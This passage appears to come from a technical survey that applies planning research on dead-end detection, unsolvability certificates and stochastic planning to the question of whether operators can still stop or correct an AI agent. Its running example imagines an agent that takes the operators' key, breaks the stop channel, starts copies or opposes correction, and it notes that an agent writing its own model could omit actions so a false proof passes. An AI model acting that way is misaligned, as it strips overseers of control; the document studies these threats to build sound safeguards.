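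Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2017), in *Search and Learn*, compared a complete version with a size-limited one on 691 tasks that have no solution, allowing 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each. The complete version proved 427 of them unsolvable and the size-limited one proved 408. The complete version proved more of the 325 tasks with scarce resources unsolvable (295 against 258), but fewer of the rest (132 against 150). A program that can find every dead end in principle may still run out of time or memory before it finds them all, and no known method avoids this on every task.

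### Finding traps in advance

Running h2 on every state is slow. Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner (2016), in *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends*, do the work once, before the search begins. Their algorithm, Trapper, looks for a trap, which is a formula that, once true, stays true whatever anyone does next. The states in which it is true form an inductive set, meaning that no available action leads out of the set. If the formula also rules out the goal, every state in the set is a dead end. This definition of a trap is stricter than the one used for games, where one player may be able to leave but chooses not to.

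Trapper builds its formula from combinations of at most *k* facts:

1. List every combination that can occur but can't occur in a goal state. Add a dummy node that stands for escape.
2. For each combination *B*, consider every action whose preconditions don't contradict it. Afterwards, the facts ((*B* ∪ pre) \ del) ∪ add must be true. Draw an arrow from *B* to each listed combination that these facts contain, or to the dummy node if they contain none.
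3. Mark the dummy node. Then mark every combination that has an action whose arrows all lead to marked nodes, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. Join the unmarked combinations with "or". The result is the trap.

Every action takes an unmarked combination to an unmarked successor. So if a state contains an unmarked combination, every later state will contain one too, and none of them can be a goal state.

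Running this on the maintenance agent requires adding two facts to the model, "no channel" and "no key", because Trapper combines only facts that are true. Using {channel, alone} as the goal is also simpler, since the operators can stop the agent exactly when the channel works and there is no copy. As before, the agent never hands the key back.

With *k* = 1, only "no channel" and "copy" rule out the goal. The operators may still hold the key when there is no channel, so Trapper has to allow for a repair. The repair leads to {key, channel}, which contains neither fact, so Trapper marks "no channel". It marks "copy" in the same way, which leaves the trap empty.

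With *k* = 2 there are nine combinations:

| Combination | Result |
| --- | --- |
| no channel | marked in round 1, because a repair may escape |
| no channel, key | marked in round 1, same reason |
| no channel, alone | marked in round 1, same reason |
| copy | marked in round 1, because removing the copy may escape |
| copy, key | marked in round 1, same reason |
| copy, channel | marked in round 1, same reason |
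| no channel, copy | marked in round 2, because a repair leads only to marked combinations |
| no key, no channel | never marked |
| no key, copy | never marked |

The trap is therefore "key gone and channel broken, or key gone and copy running", which describes states 6, 7 and 8. Trapper needs pairs because neither a broken channel nor a missing key is a dead end on its own. The operators can repair the channel if they have the key, and they don't need the key while the channel works and no copy is running. If the agent could hand the key back, that action would lead from both remaining pairs to marked ones, and the trap would be empty. This agrees with the earlier result that the operators can correct a helpful agent from every state.

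The h1 test found the same three states using single facts because it starts from a complete state, which specifies whether the operators hold the key, whereas a trap has to hold for every state that matches it. But traps can reveal dead ends that h1 misses. If repairing the channel always starts a copy, and removing a copy always breaks the channel, the operators can never have a working channel and no copy at the same time unless they start that way. The h1 test ignores these side effects and finds a plan from state 3. Trapper finds the trap "no channel or copy" using single facts, because each action that makes one of these facts false makes the other true. Lipovetzky and colleagues give an example of the same form, with two counters that reset each other.

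Applying the tests to all three versions of the example gives the following results, where the agent never hands the key back:

| Test | Reusable key (dead ends 6, 7, 8) | Single-use code (dead ends 5, 6, 7, 8) | Repairs that undo each other (dead ends 3 to 8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | finds all | misses 5 | misses 3, 4, 5 |
| h2 | finds all | finds all | finds all |
| Pattern databases, two variables each | finds all | misses 5 | finds all |
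| Traps, single facts | misses all | misses all | finds all |
| Traps, up to two facts | finds all | finds all | finds all |

The two tests that use pairs of facts find every state from which the goal is out of reach here only because the example is small. In a Sokoban position that Lipovetzky and colleagues describe, one box stands at each end of a narrow passage and the player is outside it. A trap needs three facts to describe this position, the locations of the player and both boxes, so traps limited to pairs miss it, and so does h2. Trapper finds every such state if every fact has an opposite and *k* equals the number of facts, but then its graph is at least as large as the full list of states.

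### How well do traps work?

To test Trapper, Lipovetzky and colleagues expanded the same 10,000 states in each task with each method, and counted how many of the states they generated each method could discard as dead ends. They used eight domains that contain dead ends. The table gives the average number discarded:

| Domain | h1 | Traps, single facts | h2 | Traps, up to two facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
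| Airport | 640 | 195 | 683 | 665 |
| Floortile | 7,278 | 6,295 | 7,777 | 9,549 |
| Mystery | 921 | 2,399 | 3,378 | 2,526 |
| Parc | 5,874 | 8,695 | 8,154 | 9,155 |
| Peg solitaire | 461 | 0 | 1,155 | 0 |
| Sokoban | 2,681 | 2,472 | 2,776 | 2,683 |
| Trucks | 18,663 | 18,650 | 18,688 | 18,663 |
| Woodworking | 299,820 | 299,820 | out of time | out of time |

Neither approach is consistently better. Two-fact traps discarded more states than h2 in Floortile and Parc, and fewer in five other domains. The traps were empty in peg solitaire, although h2 found more than a thousand dead ends among the same states, so an empty trap is no evidence that a task has no dead ends.

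Traps have a clearer advantage in speed. A run with single-fact traps took 6.5 seconds on average, against 584 seconds for h1, though Woodworking accounts for much of that gap. A run with two-fact traps took 290 seconds, against 848 for the h2 test. Building the traps took 287 of those 290 seconds, and using them took only about three. This suits a guard that has to check every move of a running agent, because the slow calculation happens before deployment and the checks afterwards are fast. The company would need to repeat the slow calculation whenever someone gave the agent a new kind of action.

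### The 2016 competition

Most earlier planning competitions rewarded programs for finding plans, but the Unsolvability International Planning Competition of 2016 gave points only for correctly identifying tasks that have no plan. Each program had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per task, and had to answer "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown". The organisers mixed in solvable tasks so that a program couldn't score by always answering "unsolvable". A single false "unsolvable" disqualified a program for the whole domain, so false alarms were penalised much more heavily than misses.

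Aidos, from a team at Basel, British Columbia and Freiburg, won. According to the 2020 release of *Fast Downward Aidos*, each of its three versions proved more tasks unsolvable than any other team's entry. Aidos runs several methods in turn, as Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues (2016) explain in *Fast Downward Aidos*. One is a search with a pattern database of dead ends. Another, dead-end potentials, scores each state by adding up weights for the facts and pairs of facts true in it. If no action can lower the score, and the current state scores higher than every goal state, the goal is out of reach. A program can find suitable weights by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

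For operators with single-use codes, a suitable score is the number of faults minus the number of unused codes. A repair reduces both by one, so the score stays the same, and the agent's moves never lower it. A goal state has no faults, so its score is at most zero. Any state with more faults than unused codes scores at least one, so it is a dead end. This test also detects the case of three faults and two codes, which h2 missed, and it works for larger numbers too.

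When Seipp and colleagues ran the components separately, each did well on different tasks. One competition domain starts with three pebbles in the corner of a board. Moving a pebble removes it and puts new ones on two neighbouring squares, and the goal is to clear the corner, which is impossible. Dead-end potentials proved this for all 23 boards, while the pattern databases proved it for only 6. In a domain about deliveries with limited fuel, the better of two pattern databases solved 14 of 29 tasks and the potentials solved 5. This is a good argument for combining detectors, because adding another sound one can only increase the number of dead ends found, setting aside the time it takes to run.

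Steinmetz and Hoffmann ran Aidos, the winning planner, on 327 unsolvable tasks from the competition. It proved 236 of them unsolvable and gave no answer within the limits for the other 91.

### Learning traps during a search

Trapper has to consider every small combination of facts, including many that never matter, and it can't use larger ones without a huge graph. Steinmetz and Hoffmann's program instead gets its combinations from the search. If the search explores everything reachable from a group of states without finding the goal, those states are dead ends. The program then looks for a more general description of them that is still a trap.

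Suppose a search starts in state 8, where the key is gone, the channel is broken and a copy is running. No move changes anything, so the search ends at once. The program picks one fact that conflicts with the goal, such as "no channel". This fact alone isn't a trap, because a repair might be possible, so the program adds "no key". Together they are a trap, so the program stops without adding the copy. The rule it learns from state 8 also covers state 6, which it never visited.

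Steinmetz and Hoffmann also let traps build on an existing detector. An ordinary trap has no exits, but theirs can have exits that lead to states the detector already reports. With the single-use code, h1 reports states 6, 7 and 8 but misses state 5. Every move out of state 5 leads to one of those three, so state 5 is a trap relative to h1. The program can add it without first describing the other three itself. Earlier ways of learning about dead ends had to cover those states again.

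Without any other detector, learning traps raised the number of tasks proved unsolvable from 182 to 445 of 691. Computing traps in advance raised it only to 199, so Trapper looks weaker here than in its own test. Almost all of the gain from learning came from the 325 tasks with scarce resources, where the number rose from 34 to 304. On the 327 competition tasks, it fell slightly, from 131 to 129. In peg solitaire, the learned traps never applied to any other states, so learning them only took up time. Adding trap learning to an adapted version of Aidos raised its total from 544 to 586, again with a large gain on the tasks with scarce resources and a small loss on the competition tasks.

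This pattern is fairly encouraging for oversight. Operators often have several ways to stop an agent, such as backup keys, second administrators or spare machines, and may lose them one at a time. That is more like running out of fuel than like peg solitaire. But nobody has tested trap learning on such a model, so the resemblance is only a reason to try it.

### Detectors learned from examples

All of these methods analyse one task at a time. Ståhlberg, Francès and Seipp (2021), in *Learning Generalized Unsolvability Heuristics for Classical Planning*, looked for rules that work for a whole domain. Their program explores small tasks completely, labels each state as solvable or unsolvable, and learns a logical formula that separates the two. It then applies the formula to tasks it hasn't seen. Of the unsolvable states, they kept only those that a single action can reach from a solvable state,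 for both training and testing. A guard needs to recognise these same states, because the action that leads into one is the last it can usefully block.

The method worked very well in a domain called Spanner, where an agent walks down a one-way corridor, picks up single-use spanners, and has to tighten the nuts at the end. The learned formula found all of the dead ends, while the h1 test found 5%, h2 found 13% and h3 found 31%. The formula compares the number of loose nuts with the number of usable spanners still within reach, and Ståhlberg and colleagues state that it is provably correct for every task in the domain. An equivalent rule for the operators would compare faults with unused codes, and would apply however many servers the company had.

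In Nomystery, another transport domain with limited fuel, the results were much worse. A decision tree found 92% of the dead ends, but only 65% of its alarms were correct. A method designed to raise no false alarms on its training examples found only 12% of the dead ends in new tasks, and 87% of its alarms were correct. The h2 test found 91% with no false alarms. The decision tree's 65% depends on half of the test states being dead ends. If only one state in a hundred were a dead end and the tree's error rates stayed the same, about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

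A detector that does well on one set of planning tasks may do poorly in other domains. In *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency*, Bäckström, Jonsson and Ståhlberg (2013) presented a test that detected every unsolvable task in their comparison, though they warned that it would miss others. When Ståhlberg and colleagues later ran this test on six domains, it found none of the dead ends in two. A company should therefore test a detector on models of its own systems before relying on it for an agent's stop channel.

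Training data can also leave out dead ends. Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, trained neural networks to guide a search in Sokoban. The training examples were solved puzzles, which contained no dead ends, so the network that estimated how close a state was to the goal never learned to penalise them. Between 9% and 22% of the states the programs encountered were dead ends, depending on the search method, and the methods that planned several moves ahead encountered fewer. Similarly, a network trained only on records in which operators always kept control of an AI agent would probably not learn to penalise states from which they can no longer correct it.

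Some newer work uses learned verdicts only to choose which states to explore first. Musayev's 2025 poster, *Combining Policies and Heuristics for Classical Planning*, puts states labeled "solvable" at the front of the queue. A wrong label delays a state but doesn't discard it, so the planner can tolerate false alarms that would have led to disqualification in 2016. The detectors' success rates above come from experiments published between 2013 and 2021, and current programs may well do better, but relaxations still miss dead ends for the same reasons.

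### Alarms and silence

If a sound detector raises an alarm, no sequence of moves in the model leads to correction. These methods assume a helpful agent, so the alarm also holds for any other agent, but it depends on which actions the model includes. The alarm in state 6 is correct only if the agent never returns the key and the model omits no other way for the operators to stop the agent. Learned detectors give this guarantee only if someone proves the formula correct.

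When a detector doesn't flag a state, the operators may be able to correct the agent from there, or the detector may be too weak or have run out of time. A detector may also leave a state unflagged because of what it assumes about the agent. Under their assumption, all of these methods correctly leave state 3 unflagged if the key is reusable, but the operators can't correct the agent from that state if it opposes correction.

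Overseers can get better evidence from a plan than from a detector's failure to flag a state, because a sequence of moves that ends in a successful stop proves that correction is possible in the model. A guard could therefore use the competition's three answers. It would allow a move if the planner finds a correction plan from the resulting state, and block it if a detector proves that there is none. If the answer is "unknown", a person would have to decide, or the guard would block the move to be safe. Blocking these moves would stop some harmless ones, especially in large systems, where the planner often runs out of time. If the agent may resist, the planner would have to find a policy instead of a plan, which is harder.

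A plan is also easy to check by stepping through it in the model to see whether it ends in a stop. An alarm is harder to check because it means that no possible sequence of moves ends in a stop.

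## How can a claim that something is unreachable be checked independently?

The organisers of the 2016 competition could catch a false claim that a task was unsolvable only if they already knew it could be solved. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, found that a leading planner sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a certain length existed.

Eriksson (2019), in *Certifying Planning Systems*, recommends checking each answer a planner gives. Proving the planner's entire code correct is possible in principle, but Eriksson considers it infeasible for many modern planners because they are so complex. Instead, the planner supplies evidence with its answer, and a separate, much simpler program checks the evidence. The check verifies only the answer for that task, and only if the checker is correct. When a task has a plan, the plan is the evidence, but until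 2017 planners had nothing comparable for unsolvable tasks.

### A set of states that no action leaves

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, proposed the inductive certificate. For a state *s*, it is a set *S* of states that meets three conditions:

1. *S* contains *s*.
2. *S* contains no goal state.
3. Every action available in a state of *S* leads to a state in *S*.

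Eriksson, Röger and Helmert's *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning* gives an example from Sokoban in which the only box stands against an outer wall. The player can push the box along the wall but never away from it. If the square the box must reach is not along that wall, the set of all positions with the box against the wall is a certificate that the puzzle can't be solved from any of them.

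A certificate exists exactly when the state is a dead end. Suppose *s* has a certificate *S*. Every sequence of actions from *s* starts in *S* (condition 1) and stays there (condition 3), so it never reaches a goal state (condition 2), and *s* is a dead end. Now suppose *s* is a dead end, and let *S* be the set of all states reachable from *s*, including *s* itself (condition 1). An action taken in a reachable state leads to a reachable state, so *S* meets condition 3. *S* contains no goal state because *s* is a dead end, so it also meets condition 2.

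The set of reachable states may be very large, so a practical certificate is a formula that describes a set without listing its members. In the maintenance example, suppose again that the agent never hands the key back, and that the goal is {channel, alone}. The formula "no key and no channel" is then a certificate for state 6. It is true in state 6 and false in every goal state, and no action makes it false, because repairing the channel requires the key. If the model had thirty facts instead of three, the same formula would describe more than 250 million states.

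For each action, the checker builds a formula that links the facts before the action to the facts afterwards. It then tests whether the certificate must hold after the action if it held before. The checker doesn't go through the states one by one, so the number of tests depends on the number of actions instead.

Each test could still take a very long time if the certificate were an arbitrary formula. Eriksson and colleagues therefore use three restricted forms, for which checking time grows only polynomially with the size of the certificate and the task. One is the binary decision diagram, which stores a formula as a branching graph. The other two are lists of conditions that must all hold. In a 2-CNF formula, each condition joins at most two facts or negated facts with "or". In a Horn formula, a condition can join more than two, but at most one of them can be a fact without a negation.

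### Splitting a certificate into parts

Some sets have no short description in any of these forms, but a planner may be able to describe them in parts. If the key is a single-use code, for example, a certificate for state 5 can have three parts:

| Part | States | Where actions lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | state 5 alone | repairing the channel leads to part C; removing the copy or taking the key leads to part B; other actions stay in A |
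| B | no key and no channel | all actions stay in B |
| C | no key and a copy running | all actions stay in C |

Each action leads from a given part into a single part, so the checker never has to combine the parts into one large formula. More generally, the checker may have to examine up to *r* parts at once. For any fixed *r*, checking takes polynomial time if the parts are represented as binary decision diagrams. Without a limit on how many parts must be examined at once, no efficient check exists in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

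Planners that search with a dead-end detector can produce certificates of this kind automatically. Each state that the search examines becomes its own part of the certificate, like state 5, and each dead end that the detector reports comes with a set like B or C. Traps from Trapper split in the same way, with one part for each combination of facts. A certificate can also be the overlap of several sets, which suits the h2 test because each pair of facts that h2 rules out gives one of the sets.

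### How many claims did the checker confirm?

Eriksson and colleagues added certificates to Fast Downward, a widely used planning program, and ran it on 702 unsolvable tasks. They tried two heuristics, merge-and-shrink and hmax, which recognises the same dead ends as h1.

| Heuristic | Tasks proved unsolvable | Certificates produced | Certificates verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hmax | 212 | 136 | 123 |
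| Merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

The planner had 30 minutes per task and the checker had 4 hours, each with 2 GiB of memory. Whenever the checker finished, it found the certificate valid. It confirmed 58% of the planner's claims with hmax and 70% with merge-and-shrink. The other claims may well be true, but a cautious overseer would have to treat them as unknown. With hmax, 34 of the 76 missing certificates were in Nomystery, where fuel is limited. This is discouraging for oversight because ways of stopping an agent may also run out.

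### Proofs made of short steps

Each of these certificates has to use the same form for all its parts. The h2 test needs Horn or 2-CNF formulas and merge-and-shrink needs decision diagrams, so a planner that used both couldn't certify its result. *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) replaces the single certificate with a proof made of short statements, which can use different forms.

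The proof shows that certain states are "dead", meaning that no plan passes through them, either because they are dead ends or because no sequence of actions reaches them from the start. The checker tests some statements directly against the task and derives the others using eleven fixed rules. The most important rule is that a set *S* is dead if every action from *S* leads either back into *S* or to a set already known to be dead, and any goal states in *S* are also known to be dead.

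Any inductive certificate can be turned into a proof of seven lines. For state 6, with *S* as the set of states with no key and no channel, the proof is:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | State 6 is in *S*. | direct test |
| 2 | *S* contains no goal states. | direct test |
| 3 | Every action from *S* leads to *S*. | direct test |
| 4 | The empty set is dead. | rule |
| 5 | The goal states in *S* are dead. | lines 2 and 4 |
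| 6 | *S* is dead. | lines 3, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | State 6 is dead. | lines 1 and 6 |

If state 6 is the starting state, one more rule gives the conclusion that the task is unsolvable.

On 697 tasks, with the same limits as before, the checker confirmed nearly every proof that the planners produced:

| Method | Tasks proved unsolvable | Proofs produced | Proofs verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hmax | 211 | 168 | 167 |
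| Merge-and-shrink | 230 | 191 | 184 |
| Merge-and-shrink with h2 | 204 | 199 | 195 |
| Test that improves during the search | 385 | 386 | 383 |

The proofs were often much smaller than the older certificates for merge-and-shrink. In one extreme case, the proof was 60 KiB and the corresponding certificate was 19.2 GiB.

The method in the last row comes from another planner by Steinmetz and Hoffmann. At first, the checker rejected its proofs in two domains. Eriksson and colleagues found that the program used a stronger test than its paper described, because it also considered pairs of facts that can never be true together. The proofs passed once they included these pairs. The check exposed this discrepancy without anyone having to suspect it, which is a good argument for checking routinely.

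### Checkers that need less trust

A checker can have bugs too. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) avoid writing most of a new checker by translating planning tasks into a language that an existing one, VeriPB, can read. VeriPB is formally verified, which means that its developers have a machine-checked proof that it is correct. Statements in this language are inequalities between weighted sums of variables that are 0 or 1. The planner supplies a condition, along with proofs that it holds at the start, that every action preserves it, and that no goal state satisfies it.

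Inequalities work well when the argument involves counting. Suppose there are three faults and the operators have two single-use codes. Let *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ be 1 for each fault that is still present, and let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be 1 for each code that is gone. The certificate is a single line:

*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + *u*₁ + *u*₂ ≥ 3

This is the same argument as with dead-end potentials. The sum starts at 3 and no move lowers it. A state with no faults has a sum of at most 2, so no sequence of moves can reach one.

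*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) covers tasks in which actions take time and can overlap. Timing matters for oversight because the number of uncorrectable states may depend on how quickly the humans and the agent can act. The system translates the task into a network of timed automata, which are simple machines with clocks. An unverified program then searches the network and produces a certificate, which a verified checker examines. Wang and Abdulaziz also used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the translation never loses a valid plan. If it did, the checker might correctly certify that the network has no solution even though the original task has one.

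Users still have to trust Isabelle's core, the compiler, the hardware and a few other components, but not the program that searches the network. The system proved 75 of 397 benchmark instances unsolvable. Four unverified alternatives proved between 66 and 146, and a fifth proved 2, so the extra assurance doesn't seem to reduce coverage much.

One of the unverified components is the grounder, which expands general rules into specific facts and actions. A company might write "no agent may take the key of any server", which the grounder would turn into thousands of statements about particular agents and servers. If it skipped one server, the certificate would be valid for the wrong task. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "trust gap" between what the user specifies and what the solver receives. The paper presents a grounder that records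 every rewriting step and a small checker that replays the steps to confirm that the result is equivalent to the original. The grounder handles a fragment of first-order logic, not planning languages, and nobody has formally verified the checker yet. The grounder completed 505 of 515 test instances, and the checker ran out of memory on 66 of those. Checking usually took two to three times as long as grounding.

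### Reversing the goal

A certificate that correction is out of reach comes too late to prevent the loss of control, though it might help the overseers decide to cut the power. They can get a certificate while they can still correct the agent by reversing the goal. The new task starts in the current state, includes the moves of both the agent and the operators, and has an uncorrectable state as its goal. A certificate that this task has no plan proves that no sequence of moves in the model leads to a loss of control.

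A planner chooses every move to help reach the goal, so planning for correction assumes a helpful agent. Planning for a loss of control assumes that the agent does the worst it can and that the operators make every possible mistake. A certificate that loss of control is unreachable therefore covers any agent limited to the actions in the model. The overseers still need an assumption about the agent's behaviour to decide which states count as uncorrectable.

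With a passive agent, these are states 6, 7 and 8. Suppose the company sets its access controls so that the agent cannot take the key. The single fact "the operators hold the key" is then a certificate for the reversed task:

1. It is true in state 1, where the process starts.
2. It is false in states 6, 7 and 8.
3. No remaining action makes it false.

The agent can still break the channel and start copies, but the operators can always undo this once the agent stops interfering.

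The same certificate fails if the agent opposes correction. States 3, 4 and 5 are then uncorrectable as well, and the operators hold the key in all three, so the set contains goal states of the reversed task. No other certificate would work either. The agent can go from state 1 to state 3 in one move by breaking the channel, and a certificate exists only if there is no such plan. The company would have to block different moves, and each choice of guard has its own certificate:

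| Assumed agent | States to avoid | What the guard blocks | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive | 6, 7, 8 | taking the key | the operators hold the key |
| Passive, with as few moves blocked as possible | 6, 7, 8 | moves into states 6, 7 and 8 | the operators hold the key, or the channel works and there is no copy |
| Random | 5, 6, 7, 8 | moves that leave two safeguards missing | at least two of the three safeguards are in place |
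| Opposing | 3 to 8 | breaking the channel, starting a copy | the channel works and there is no copy |

Hardware faults can be added as actions that no guard can block. If the channel can fail by itself, the certificate in the first row still holds because it doesn't depend on the channel. The certificate in the last row no longer holds, and no guard on the agent could replace it, because the fault alone leads from state 1 to state 3.

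The reversed task also needs a correct list of uncorrectable states. If the list came from an incomplete detector, the certificate might rule out states 6 and 7 but not a dead end that the detector missed. It is safer to show that correction works from every state in the certificate's set. With a passive agent, operators who hold the key need nothing else to repair the channel and remove the copy, after which they can stop everything. So the full argument for the first row is that nobody can take the key away and that the key is enough to stop the agent, neither of which requires a dead-end detector to show.

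The operators don't need a new certificate after every move, because no move leads out of the set. If someone gives the agent a new tool, the checker only has to test the new actions. Suppose the tool replaces admin keys by deleting the old key before issuing a new one. The test would fail on the deletion, so the company would know which action to change.

Where no certificate exists, a lower bound on plan cost may still be useful, and Dold and colleagues' method can also prove such bounds. If a plan's cost counts only the agent's moves, an unguarded agent needs at least two moves to get from state 1 to state 6, 7 or 8. Operators who inspect the system after every agent move would therefore have a chance to stop the agent before it reaches a passive-agent dead end.

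### Who produces the proof, and who checks it?

Anyone can produce the proof, because a false one fails the check. A company could use an untrusted planner or a language model, or let an agent requesting a new permission submit its own proof. AI models wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines in Wang and Abdulaziz's extension of the system to numeric quantities, and Isabelle checked the proofs. People still have to read the theorem statement, because Isabelle only confirms that the proof establishes it.

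The overseers still have to trust the checker and the model, so the agent shouldn't be able to change either. An agent that wrote its own model could leave out the action that takes the key, and its proof would pass despite the omission. It would be sensible for the people who run the servers to write the list of actions, and for the checker to run on a machine the agent can't access. They also need to make sure the real system blocks every action the model assumes is blocked. If the model assumes the agent cannot take the key, the server's permissions have to prevent it, because telling the agent not to take the key isn't enough.

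A certificate based on permissions stays valid when the company replaces the agent, as long as the new agent has the same permissions. Baheri and Wei's work on runtime certificates for tool-using agents tests a related idea, but it limits the probability of harm rather than proving harm impossible. The same filter controlled seven agents, six built on language models and one scripted, without being rebuilt for each. Without the filter, the scripted agent did no harm, while the worst language-model agent caused harm in 84.7% of its runs. With the filter, no agent caused harm in 1,050 runs. The method assumes that the halt command works. A reversed-goal certificate could support this assumption by proving that the system always stays in states where the command works.

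Certifying what an agent is able to do also avoids a limit on certifying the agent itself. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any method for certifying agents as safe misses some safe agent. A planning task has finitely many states, so a certificate always exists if the task is unsolvable. However, Wang and Abdulaziz note that certificates can be exponentially long in the size of the task, which may make them too long to use. This is a reason to design permissions that make unreachability easier to prove. A simple rule such as "the agent never takes the key" forbids some harmless moves, but in a large system it may be the only rule that anyone can prove sufficient.

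## What changes when the outcomes of actions are uncertain?

A certificate can exist only if the loss of control is impossible, and in real systems some risk usually remains. Repairs fail, disks break, and software does things its developers didn't expect. Overseers who can't rule out a loss of control can still ask how likely it is and how much they should give up to make it less likely.

### Why the expected cost becomes infinite

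Planning researchers usually model such tasks as a stochastic shortest path problem (SSP), a Markov decision process in which each action has a cost and the planner looks for the policy that reaches a goal at the lowest expected cost. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, give two conditions for an SSP. Some policy must reach the goal with probability 1 from every state, and any policy that might not reach the goal from a state must have an infinite expected cost there.

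The requirement that success be possible from every state rules out dead ends. In the maintenance example, suppose the random agent idles, breaks the channel, takes the key or starts a copy, each with probability 1/4, and each operator move has a cost of 1. In state 5, with the channel broken and a copy running, the operators may lose the key before they fix both faults. They would then wait forever and incur a cost of 1 each round. Even a small probability of this infinite cost makes the expected cost infinite.

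As a result, a planner that compares only expected costs ranks every policy as equally bad. Operators who start repairs at once have a 67% chance of eventually stopping the agent, compared with less than 4% if they wait ten rounds first. Both policies have an infinite expected cost, so the planner has no basis for choosing to start at once.

### Goal probability

The goal probability of a state *s*, written *P\**(*s*), is the highest chance, over all policies, of ever reaching the goal from *s*. It is 1 in a goal state. In any other state it satisfies

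*P\**(*s*) = max over actions *a* of Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · *P\**(*s′*),

where *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*. Kolobov and colleagues define a dead end as a state with *P\** = 0.

In states 1 and 2 the operators can stop the agent immediately, so *P\** = 1. In state 3 they repair the channel. The agent's reply then leads to state 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. Removing the copy in state 4 has the same four outcomes, so states 3 and 4 share a value *p*:

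*p* = ¼ · 1 + ¼ · 1 + ¼ · *p* + ¼ · *p*, which gives *p* = 1.

Suppose the operators repair the channel in state 5. If the agent then idles or tries to start a copy, the process is in state 4, from which success is certain. If it breaks the channel again, they are back in state 5. If it takes the key, they are in state 7, where *P\** = 0. The value *q* of state 5 is therefore

*q* = ½ · 1 + ¼ · *q* + ¼ · 0, which gives *q* = 2/3.

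Removing the copy first gives the same value, and waiting gives a lower one. So state 5 is a dead end if the overseers require certainty, but not if a dead end must have *P\** = 0. Only states 6, 7 and 8 meet that stricter condition, and detectors for ordinary planning tasks can still find them.

The figure of 2/3 depends heavily on how the agent behaves. If it takes the key only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other moves, the operators' chance in state 5 rises to 98.5%. If it takes the key 90% of the time, the chance falls to 7%. The value of states 3 and 4 is 1 in both cases. An alarm that sounds only when the chance is zero therefore doesn't need accurate probabilities, but one that sounds whenever the chance is below 90% does. Someone would have to estimate those probabilities from records.

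Goal probability also doesn't reflect how long success takes. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) describes a version in which the planner maximises the chance of reaching the goal within a cost limit. With a limit of four moves, the operators' chance is 87.5% from state 3 and 44% from state 5. This version suits overseers who need to stop an agent before it does much damage, but it takes more computation because the planner must also track the cost so far.

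### How the calculation can go wrong

The usual way to compute these values is value iteration, which starts with a guess for every state and repeatedly recalculates each value from the equation above until the values settle. For *P\**, they may settle on the wrong numbers.

Suppose the program starts with a guess of 1 for every state. In state 8 the operators can only wait, which leaves them in state 8, so its value stays at 1. States 6 and 7 lead only to themselves and to state 8, so their values stay at 1 too. The program then wrongly reports that the operators can certainly stop the agent when starting from any of the eight states. These values satisfy the equation, but other values do too. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) explains that the true values are the smallest solution.

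*Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs* (Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with the shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The planner maximises the probability of a successful shutdown and receives no penalty for its actions, so it can insert and raise the control rods forever without lowering its score. The paper's method, FRET, updates the values of states until they converge, then looks for groups of states that contain no goal and that the seemingly best actions never leave. The states in such a group are dead ends if no other action leaves it either; otherwise, the goal may still be reachable. FRET corrects the values in both cases and starts again.

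Starting with a guess of 0 for every non-goal state avoids false solutions, because the values then rise towards the true ones. But the program needs a rule for when to stop, and according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular verification tools had no sound one until about a decade earlier. Suppose a repair works once in ten thousand attempts and otherwise changes nothing. The true value is 1, but the first round of calculation raises the estimate only from 0 to 0.0001. A program that stops when changes fall below 0.001 would report 0.0001 as the answer. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) notes that such errors also affect real case studies. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes a remedy called interval iteration, which computes a lower and an upper bound and stops once they are close. This method first transforms the loops that would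 keep the upper bound too high.

If the overseers compute the chance of correction, a value that is too low causes a false alarm. If they instead compute the chance of losing control, as in the reversed task used for certificates, a value that is too low understates the danger.

### Avoidable dead ends, and two kinds of penalty

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld extend SSPs to three kinds of problem with dead ends. In the easiest kind, dead ends exist, but some policy is certain to avoid them from a known starting state. State 3 is such a starting state, because operators who keep repairing never reach state 5, 6, 7 or 8. Value iteration over all the states never finishes, because the costs of the dead ends keep growing. A search from the starting state can still find the best policy, because the growing costs make policies that lead to dead ends look worse than those that avoid them.

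If no policy is certain to avoid the dead ends, the planner can charge a finite penalty, *D*, for entering one. This leads to a paradox. Suppose *D* = 10 and the only action in some state costs 1.1. It reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and a dead end with probability 0.9. The expected cost is

1.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.1.

A dead end has a cost of only 10, so the planner ranks a hopeless state above one with a 10% chance of success. Raising *D* to 20 fixes this case but not the general problem. For any *D*, an action that has cost *ε*(*D* + 1) and succeeds with probability *ε* gives a total cost of *D* + *ε*, which is more than *D*.

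The repair is to let the planner give up anywhere by paying *D*. The equation for the expected cost *J* becomes

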